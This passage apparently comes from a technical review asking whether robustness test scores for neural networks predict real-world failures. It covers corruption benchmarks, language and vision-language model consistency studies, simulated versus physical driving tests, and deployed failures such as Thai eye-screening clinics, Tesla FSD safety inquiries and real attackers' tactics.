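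Clustering the 40 candidate corruptions by their overlap scores produced six categories. Most were intuitive, such as blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions. The categories also fit a separate group of 21 models. The correlation between models' results on two corruptions averaged 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of random corruption sets and checked how well each one predicted the accuracy that the 21 models lost on five natural datasets. Sets that covered more categories predicted these losses better. Sets of six corruptions drawn from two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural results, compared with 0.716 for those drawn from all six categories. Larger sets and sets with equal numbers from each category also did better. The best design took three corruptions from every category. The table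 compares it with two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

| Natural dataset | Established benchmarks | Three from each category |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.561 to 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.437 to 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.511 to 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 to 0.823 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 to 0.920 | 0.785 |
| Average | 0.650 to 0.702 | 0.748 |

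The new sets predicted results on drawings and other unusual images much better than the established benchmarks did, but they were worse on ImageNetV2, the dataset closest to ordinary photographs. Laugros and colleagues do not explain this result. The established benchmarks may follow ordinary accuracy more closely, and ordinary accuracy is almost enough by itself to predict results on ImageNetV2.

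Ordinary accuracy could also account for part of the other correlations. Laugros and colleagues measured how far each model's accuracy dropped, which differs from effective robustness because more accurate models tend to have smaller drops. They note that comparing drops is fair only between models with similar ordinary accuracy, and say that their models meet this condition. But their models range from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to a very large ResNeXt, and Taori and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 62% and 84% for models of these two kinds.

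The advice to use varied corruptions is still sensible, and the RobOT experiments also concluded that attack examples alone are not diverse enough. But the largest gain in the table came on images such as drawings, which are rare in most applications. A tester who knows something about the operational profile could do better by choosing corruptions that resemble it.

### Whether adversarial robustness survives a shift

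The largest of these comparisons, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 706 models and mostly tests whether adversarial robustness persists when the images shift. The researchers measured each model's accuracy under attack on ordinary test images and then on shifted ones. The results matter to someone defending a system against attackers who will not restrict themselves to images like those in the test set, but they don't show how often a model errs when nobody is attacking it.

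Natural shifts and corruptions reduced accuracy under attack by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks and by 27 points for ImageNet models. The ranking of models stayed largely the same, and for most shifts, a straight line fitted to robustness on ordinary images explained over 90% of the variance in robustness on shifted ones. But the lines were often shallow. On ImageNet, models with ten more points of robustness on ordinary images had only about one more point in artificial fog. Extending the lines to perfect robustness on ordinary ImageNet images gives an average of just 43% on shifted ones.

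The ranking had exceptions. One CIFAR-10 model lost 46 points of robustness when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other models trained by the same method had no such problem, so a developer could not have predicted the loss even by knowing the training method.

Li and colleagues also tested attacks that the models had not been trained against. Robustness to one budget or norm predicted robustness to others fairly well, with $r^2$ above 0.7. But for CIFAR-10 models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, such robustness had almost no relation to robustness against an attack that bends the image slightly. This fits the large drop in accuracy of RobOT's retrained models on inputs from other tools.

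The paper briefly reports a finding that bears directly on Claim 3. On CIFAR-10, robustness on ordinary images had no evident correlation with unattacked accuracy on shifted images, and on ImageNet the correlation was weak. The table illustrates this with five of the CIFAR-10 models, named by training method. Its last column averages over corruptions and natural shifts.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on shifted images |
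|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| AS | 95.2% | 69.5% | 79.0% |
| DyART | 93.6% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| DDPM | 88.7% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| PGD | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% |

The models rank in the same order in the first and last columns. CARD-Deck, designed to handle corruptions, has almost no adversarial robustness but the highest accuracy on shifted images. DDPM resists attacks slightly better than DyART but is 6.6 points less accurate on shifted images. A developer should have used ordinary accuracy to predict which of these models would make the fewest errors on new images when no attacker is involved.

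The lack of correlation on CIFAR-10 is partly due to which models Li and colleagues included. They trained many of the models themselves, and some of their training recipes produced high accuracy but poor robustness. A different set of models might have shown some relation between accuracy and robustness.

Ordinary accuracy does not always predict accuracy on noisy images well either. For CIFAR-10 models with standard training, it had almost no linear relation to accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, according to figures Li and colleagues take from a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues. For adversarially trained models, it explained about 80% of the variance in accuracy on those images. The two analyses scaled accuracy differently, so the comparison is not exact. A developer whose cameras produce noisy images has a reason to test on them instead of relying on the ordinary test set.

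### Vision-language models

More recent systems, called vision-language models, take an image and a question and reply in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of these models on images altered in 133 ways, which varied in kind and strength. The results show how much a robustness score can depend on which changes the tester selects. Because all the changes were artificial, the study can't establish whether the scores predict performance on natural shifts.

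How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a test that relies heavily on what is in the picture, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild blur resembling the view through textured glass lowered it by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 strongest graded changes. Enlarging the picture and other changes to its geometry lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

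Two of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B, both had 88.4% accuracy on unaltered MMBench images. In the worst of all 133 settings, Qwen lost 26.3 points and Molmo lost 33.9. But in the worst of the mild settings, Qwen lost 7.0 and Molmo lost 6.3. Which model counts as more robust depends on whether the tester expects mild or severe changes in the operational profile.

Saxena and colleagues also removed the images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, Qwen3-VL-4B was 31.5% accurate with the images and only 7.1 points worse without them. It also appeared very robust on this test, where 95% of the mild changes lowered its accuracy by at most one point. Damaging an image has little effect on a model that gets little information from it. The classifier that labels every image "dog" is a more extreme case, and a developer could easily mistake this insensitivity for reliability.

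### Language models

A typical robustness test for language models rewords a question and checks whether the answer stays the same. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each question in 24 versions. The versions differed in the question's wording, the worked examples included with it, stray characters, and how randomly the model chose its words. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

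Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, an easy test of whether a film review is positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, and that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

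Ordinary accuracy again looks like a confounder, but the 92.4% does not mean that accuracy is enough to choose between two models. Each data point is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of the variation is between easy and hard tasks. A developer usually compares several models on one task, where models of similar accuracy can differ a great deal in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

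Part of the relation between accuracy and consistency is also built into the measure, because a model that answers all 24 versions of a question correctly is consistent on that question. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this by comparing the results with a model whose errors fall at random. With 96% accuracy, such a model would get all 24 versions right on $0.96^{24}$, or 38%, of the questions. Real models did far better, which is unsurprising because errors are concentrated on hard questions. A model that always gave the same right answers to 96 of 100 questions and the same wrong answers to the other four would have 96% accuracy and perfect consistency.

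Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used only benchmark questions, so their result does not show whether gpt-oss-120b's greater consistency would mean fewer errors for its users. Testing that would require a sample of what users ask. The researchers also left out adversarial attacks, so the result does not apply to deliberately misleading prompts.

### Driver monitoring

*Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026), a small study of driver-monitoring software, compared six compact networks that judge from a camera image whether a driver's eyes are open. The networks were trained on MRL Eye, a set of near-infrared photographs of eyes. All six did well on the ordinary test, which used other people from the same dataset. Florez-Zela also tested them, without further training, on RT-BENE, which shows people blinking in more natural surroundings.

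The score was macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and gives both classes equal weight. All six models scored between 0.957 and 0.979 on MRL Eye, but between 0.207 and 0.777 on RT-BENE. The small differences on MRL Eye did not indicate how widely the scores would vary on RT-BENE. The models' ranking also changed between the ordinary test, the tests with artificial noise, blur and lighting changes, and RT-BENE.

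Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, and part of the drop comes from a difference in labels, because closed eyes are labeled in MRL Eye and blinks in RT-BENE. About 96% of the RT-BENE frames show open eyes, so a program that always answered "open" would have a macro-F1 of 0.49, more than twice the worst network's score.

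## Driving experiments that repeat simulated tests on physical vehicles

Claim 1, that the same failure recurs in use, is easiest to check in driving. Researchers can test a steering network on individual altered road images, then in a simulated car, and then in a physical car on a track of the same shape as the simulated road. If an alteration makes both cars leave the track, the failure has recurred. These experiments let researchers match individual failures, whereas the comparisons across many models only let them match overall scores.

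On a closed track, researchers still choose the road and the obstacles, so the test differs from real use, which is reflected in data such as crash and recall records from public roads. But a physical test adds a real camera, changing light and motors that take time to respond, all of which a robustness test on stored images lacks.

Test results may fail to carry over from the network's predictions to the car's driving, or from simulation to a physical car. The network may misjudge an image without the car leaving the road, or do well on image tests and still steer the car off it. Similarly, a simulated car may leave the road in conditions that a physical car handles well, or stay on the road in conditions where a physical car leaves it.

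### From a wrong steering angle to a car off the road

In offline testing, the network predicts a steering angle for each recorded image, and the tester compares that angle with a reference angle. The predictions do not affect the next image. In online testing, the network steers a simulated or physical car, so every steering command changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image.

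This feedback can absorb an error or amplify it, as a simplified calculation shows. Let $e_t$ be the car's distance from the lane centre at image $t$, $d$ the sideways error that the network adds at each image, and $a$ the share of the existing offset that remains after the network reacts to what it sees:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d$$

Suppose $d$ is 1 cm and the car starts in the centre. If $a = 0.9$, the network corrects a tenth of the offset each time, and the car stays within 10 cm of the centre. If $a = 1$, the network corrects nothing, and the car is 1 m off after 100 images, or five seconds at 20 images per second. If $a = 1.05$, because the network responds badly to views from near the edge of the lane, the car is 1.5 m off after 44 images. A single large error can be harmless by comparison. If $a = 0.9$ and an error moves the car 50 cm off course, that offset shrinks to about 6 cm within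 20 images.

Offline testing measures $d$ but reveals little about $a$ if the driver who recorded the images stayed near the middle of the lane.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They ran three steering networks from a 2016 Udacity competition through 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, with varied roads, traffic and weather. A network failed offline if its average steering error over a scenario was at least 2.5°. It failed online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre. They chose the limits to correspond, since a car pointing 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

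| Network | Passed both | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The test results disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the network. An earlier conference version, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also found large disagreement, using two networks and 50 scenarios.

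Of the 76 offline failures, 74 (97%) were also online failures. But the networks drove so badly in the simulator that they also failed online in 77% of the scenarios they had passed offline, so the 97% is weaker support for Claim 1 than it appears. The offline tests also missed two thirds of the online failures.

In one of the missed failures, the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. At 30 km/h, a car pointing 1° off course drifts about 15 cm per second, or about 1.5 m in ten seconds if nothing corrects it.

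Online testing is slow, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for cases where developers could skip it. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road shape and weather, and searched for rules that predict when offline and online testing agree. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for agreement was right only 71% of the time. That rule applied to one of the three networks, and the rules for the other two were quite different.

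Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, argued that much of the disagreement came from how the earlier work measured offline error. Averaging the error over a whole scenario can hide a few seconds of bad driving at the end of a long stretch of good driving. The reference steering angles were also unreliable because they came from the simulator's autopilot, which stays in its lane. While the network was heading off the road, the autopilot was responding to a different view, so its steering angle was wrong for the network's position.

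A replication study repeated the comparison of offline and online testing with Autumn and Chauffeur on a Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera, and on a simulated copy of it. To cause failures, the study added corruptions such as fog and blur to the camera images as the car drove. For each of the 63 images from the last three seconds before the car left the track, it used the human driver's steering angle for the most similar training image as the reference. This time, offline and online results agreed in most cases, both in simulation and on the physical car.

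So the network's outputs were usually wrong just before a failure. But a tester can identify the last three seconds only after the car has left the track, so the method is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. The successful laps also made agreement easy, because they all used unaltered images. Measuring how often offline failures are false alarms would have required laps on which the network misread corrupted images but the car stayed on the track.

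### From a simulated car to a physical one

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the same test on a physical vehicle. Part of this gap comes from the images. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real road footage and compared each network's average error on the two. For Autumn and Komanda, the errors were within 2.5° of each other in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, only 66% of the pairs were this close, and in the rest it did worse on the simulated images, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the texture of real ones.

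In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared complete laps by a physical car with laps in simulation. Their 1:16-scale Donkey Car drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre indoor track, and they built a simulated copy with the same track layout and camera settings. Three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, first drove 50 laps in each setting without leaving the track. The researchers then ran 642 laps with altered camera images. Most of these laps used one of 19 corruptions at one of five strengths, and the rest used an adversarial attack that adds the same pattern to every image to steer the car left or right.

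The table shows how many laps with corrupted images ended with the car off the track and unable to return, totaled across the three designs.

| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Off the track, simulated car | Off the track, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 6 | 8 |
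| Total | 285 | 152 | 191 |

If brief departures also count as failures, the physical car failed only slightly more often than the simulated car (206 laps versus 197), but it recovered much less often. Almost all the difference came from blur and changes in lighting.

Of the 86 corrupted laps that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. The paper's counts differ slightly between tables, but they imply that about nine in ten of the corrupted laps that failed in simulation also failed physically. This is good evidence for Claim 1, but only for the step from simulator to car. The agreement also partly reflects the range of corruption strengths tested. The heaviest blur may cause failures in both settings, and the lightest may cause none, so even a crude simulator would agree with the physical car on many laps.

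Simulated and physical results agreed less well on how severe a failure was. Stocco and colleagues scored severity from 0 to 15, depending on where the car left the track and whether it recovered. The scores matched in 58% of the 285 pairs of laps. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

Adversarial attacks, by contrast, caused failures on 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 physical ones, and no attack was worse on the physical car than in simulation. Chauffeur accounted for most of the difference, with eight failures in simulation and none on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variation in real images weaken the attacks, and they conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone. Testing only in simulation would have missed no physical failures here, but nearly a third of the simulated failures would have been false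 alarms.

Of the methods in these driving experiments, the attack is the most similar to RobOT because both use gradients to make their inputs. However, RobOT makes a different change for each image, and nobody tested those changes on the car.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the reality gap. Software added the fog, blur or attack pattern after the physical camera captured each image, so the results do not show how the car would drive in real fog. The simulated and physical cars also ran different networks with the same design, one trained on simulated images and the other on real ones, so training may explain some of the differences between the laps.

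On unaltered laps, the simulated and physical cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles but followed different paths. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulation seem a close match to reality.

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the physical car. They processed each image many times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off and measured how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with the most variation would have found 21 of the 25 physical failures. The paper reports the four missed failures as 5%, which is their share of all 86 passes, but they are 16% of the failures.

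Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a pedestrian-detection system in a second commercial simulator, and Stocco and colleagues describe the agreement between the two simulators as low.

### Four versions of the same test

When a simulated lap and a physical lap differ, the comparison cannot show why, because everything changes at once. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) changed one part at a time in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, running the same scenarios in four ways, again with a Donkey Car.

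- Software-in-the-loop: the car, its sensors and the track are all simulated.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a physical car moves around the room, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- Mixed reality: the physical car uses its own sensors, and software adds virtual objects to their data.
- Real world: the car, the sensors, the track and the obstacles are all physical.

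They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. They had trained it on real images from one room. The modular system found obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distance with light, and passed their positions to separate planning and control software.

The easiest of the three scenarios had two obstacles on straight stretches of track. A harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The last took place in a second room with a different floor, narrower lane markings and an unfamiliar background. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

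| System and scenario | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
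| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation produced failures for the end-to-end system at the bend that did not occur in the real world. It missed real-world failures of the same system in the second room and of the modular system at the bend. No failure occurred in both full simulation and the real world. Mixed reality gave the same failure count as the real world in all six rows.

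Matching failure counts are not enough for Claim 1, because the failures themselves could differ. In mixed reality, the modular system hit an obstacle at the same place as in the real world, although it left the lane at slightly different points. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different part of the track. The count of two failures in eight vehicle-in-the-loop runs therefore suggests more agreement with the real world than there was.

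### Why perception mattered more than actuation

A simulator can misrepresent what the sensors detect (perception) or how the car responds to commands (actuation). The simulated Donkey Car responded wrongly, with a left-turn radius 45% too small and a path error of about 38 cm on sharp turns. Using the physical car in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs reduced the path error to about 1 cm. The end-to-end system still failed at the bend in every one of those runs, as it had in full simulation. It stopped failing only in mixed reality, where it received real camera images with virtual additions.

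Simulated images of obstacles differed greatly from real photographs, scoring 0.21 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while the mixed images scored 0.93. The network had been trained only on real images, so it may have failed in simulation simply because the simulated track differed from its training images.

For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the LiDAR and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The system then completed all eight runs at the bend, in the real world and in full simulation. The difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The planner and motors could therefore handle the bend, and the real-world failures came from perception. The LiDAR software detected the obstacles too late on the physical car, which the simulated sensor data did not reproduce.

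This is strong evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed only the system's perception. The success of mixed reality is less surprising, since most of the system's input comes from the physical sensors. Mixed reality still requires physical testing with a car, a track and a motion-capture system, but it avoids crashes into real obstacles.

The study had few runs. If the failure rates in the second room were the same in simulation and in the real world, three failures in six runs would still all occur in the same setting about one time in ten. On the same assumption, the chance of the five-to-none split at the bend is below 1%. The study used one small car, two indoor tracks and three scenarios. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size,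 with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

The results show how well test verdicts in simulation match those on physical vehicles. They do not show whether failures found by a tool such as RobOT would recur on a car, because no tool had searched for scenarios that would make the systems fail.

### How rarely researchers compare the verdicts

Few other experiments could fill this gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) identifies 235 studies published since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the reality gap. Of these, 76% propose or assess a way to reduce it, such as making simulated images more realistic. Fifteen of those do not substantively evaluate whether it works.

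Of the 235 studies reviewed, 132 compare simulation directly with reality. But most of these measure intermediate quantities, such as how accurately software detects objects in simulated images or how closely a simulated car's speed follows a real one's. Only 34 of the 235 studies report safety outcomes such as crash rates, and 8 report pass/fail or disengagement rates. According to the review's tables, only 4 of those 8 also match simulated tests with real ones, and *Mind the Gap!* is one of them.

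Only 61 studies report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. When a new method is reported to make simulated images look more real, developers therefore usually cannot find out whether it also makes simulated verdicts more accurate. The 2025 experiment suggests that better images would help, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that their survey does not establish that closing any particular gap makes the verdicts agree. *Closing Sim2Real Gaps*, which presents an affordable platform for testing driving systems in simulation and reality, also notes the lack of standard metrics.

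Full-size vehicles appear in 76 of the surveyed studies, and small vehicles or robots in 9. Only one study examines whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one, so it is unclear how far the Donkey Car results apply to ordinary cars. The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, and companies may have better unpublished comparisons.

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners who test driving systems at nine companies in six countries. They use simulation heavily, especially for rare or dangerous situations, but their evidence from it "does not always transfer reliably to deployed vehicles". They judge a simulator by what it is used to test. One that is good enough for planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, because lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. This fits the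 results on the small car.

One engineer described another gap that none of the driving experiments examined. Engineers often compress a network and convert it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware, and the converted network may behave differently. A robustness test on the original network therefore covers a slightly different network from the one that will drive the car, so the engineers repeat the simulated tests after conversion.

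Song and colleagues relied on accounts from nine people, seven of whom they recruited through existing contacts, and did not inspect the companies' test records. Another practitioner described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions. For such failures, one successful physical run is weak evidence that a simulated failure was a false alarm.

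## Failures and attacks observed in deployed systems

Clinics, crash investigators and security companies see failures that no researcher staged. Robustness tests make small changes to stored inputs. Whether such a test would have found one of these failures beforehand depends a lot on whether someone caused the failure on purpose.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google Health built a network that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Patients could wait ten weeks for a result, which the network could in principle give in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the network.

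Google's medical AI required better images than the clinics using it could supply. It rejected any photograph below a set quality threshold, which excluded more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

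The usual robustness test would have missed this problem because it checks whether the label changes, and the system returned no label. Darkening stored photographs and counting the rejections would only have confirmed that the system rejects poor images, as its developers had designed it to do. The number of poor images depends on the clinics' rooms, cameras and workload, which are part of the operational profile.

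The error rate in use, λ, also excludes rejections. Suppose nurses take 1,000 photographs, and the system rejects 200 and misclassifies 5% of the rest. It then makes 40 errors and leaves 200 patients without an answer. If the developers removed the threshold and the system misclassified 20% of the 200 poor photographs it had rejected, it would make 80 errors in total and reject none. Whether to keep the threshold depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a second appointment.

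The medical news site MDedge reported on an American study of AI eye screening that also had trouble getting usable photographs in primary care. Robotic cameras, one suggestion in the article, could eliminate some user error. Better photographs might help these clinics more than retraining the network.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises, and relies on cameras alone. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to the opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

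By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, and NHTSA (2026) then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of further questions. As of early December 2026, it had apparently neither announced a recall nor closed the inquiry.

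NHTSA provisionally attributes the crashes it reviewed to failures in the part of FSD that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some of the crashes, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Robustness tests have found related failures, such as the driving network that steered into a guardrail when DeepXplore slightly darkened the road image. But glare can turn a mid-grey pixel white, which changes its value by 0.5, about 16 times the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. Tests with artificial fog or brightness come closer to real conditions, although in the street-scene comparison a model's score in artificial fog did not predict its score in real fog well.

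Tests also need to measure when the system warns the driver, because a system that cannot see through fog may still be safe if it hands over early enough. An engineer could thicken the fog gradually and check whether the warning comes before the system stops detecting other vehicles at a safe distance. At 30 metres per second, a car that first appears at 60 metres leaves two seconds to react. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements of this kind, including the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between an obstruction coming into view and the warning.

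Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported one of the nine crashes, which was fatal, to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine. Failures that look alike to a regulator may therefore need different repairs. Similarly, retraining on one cluster of failing inputs corrected few failures in other clusters.

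### Red lights and sudden braking

NHTSA opened another inquiry in October 2025, into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Xinhua's *US to Investigate Nearly 2.9 Million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* (2025, in Chinese) lists 58 reports of traffic violations at the time, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, and the agency had not named a cause. Some owners complained that FSD did not recognise traffic lights correctly, and others complained that it did not stop fully at red lights.

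Whether a robustness test could have helped depends on the cause of the failure. If the network mistook red for green in low sun, a tester who altered images of traffic lights might have found the problem. If the network recognised the red light but the planning software drove on anyway, the network would have passed that test.

A third inquiry, which NHTSA opened in 2022 into 695,000 Teslas after reports of unexpected braking, ended without a recall. NHTSA closed it in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That reason concerns the consequences of the braking, not its cause. A test tool that counts failures would weight an unnecessary stop the same as a missed pedestrian.

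The hazard also depends on the traffic behind the car. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, from around September 2026, describes two cars that stopped completely on freeways before other vehicles hit them. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. These stops may have had a different cause from the braking in the closed inquiry.

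All three inquiries concern one manufacturer. Cars that combine cameras with radar or LiDAR may fail in other ways, especially in fog.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Without an attacker, how much a failing input matters depends on how likely it is under the operational profile. An attacker can search for a rare failing input and submit it on purpose, so its rarity no longer protects the system.

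Let $A(x)$ equal 1 if at least one altered version of $x$ within the perturbation budget makes the model wrong, and 0 otherwise. If an attacker alters every input as harmfully as the budget allows, the error rate becomes

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}} = \int A(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

A worst-case robustness test estimates this quantity if the seeds are a random sample of the inputs seen in use and the tester's attack finds a failing input wherever one exists. The error rate under attack is then one minus the empirical robustness. These conditions are the most favorable for Claim 2, that the test score gives the error rate in use.

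Most systems receive a mixture of inputs. If attackers alter a share $a$ of them, the overall error rate is

$$(1-a)\lambda + a\,\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of ordinary inputs and 60% of attacked ones. If attackers send one input in 1,000, the overall error rate is 1.06%, and the developer can almost ignore the robustness score. If they send one in ten, as might happen with a spam filter, the error rate is 6.9% and most errors come from attacks. Even a rare attack can matter a lot if the attacker chooses a moment when an error is dangerous or profitable.

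The argument assumes that attackers are as capable as the tester, who can usually read the model's gradients, and that they stay within the test's limit on the size of changes. The score is too pessimistic if attackers have less access than the tester, and too optimistic if they can make larger changes. Spammers, for example, have no reason to keep a message within a small mathematical distance of an earlier one.

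### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers rely on simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

For the conference version of their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known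 for decades.

This evidence is useful because it comes from a system in operation, but the sample contains only pages on which the detector was unsure. Adversarial examples often make a model confidently wrong, as the altered panda did. A phishing page that the detector confidently judged benign would not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

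They also explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Its delayed responses also make it hard to learn from repeated attempts. Attackers' time costs money too. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

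Academic research has paid little attention to these costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in dollars. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that every type of attack it considered could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have in practice.

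*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects intruders on computer networks. Intruders normally cannot see the detector's gradients. The properties of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them as freely as pixels. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real gradient attacks, so it adds no independent evidence of that absence.

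Developers who expect attacks should still test for them, but with the methods attackers use. For a phishing detector, that probably means testing old tricks and unfamiliar page designs before gradient-based changes.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Altered traffic signs are the best-known way adversarial examples might cause physical harm. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. The result comes from one car, so it does not show how many others are vulnerable.

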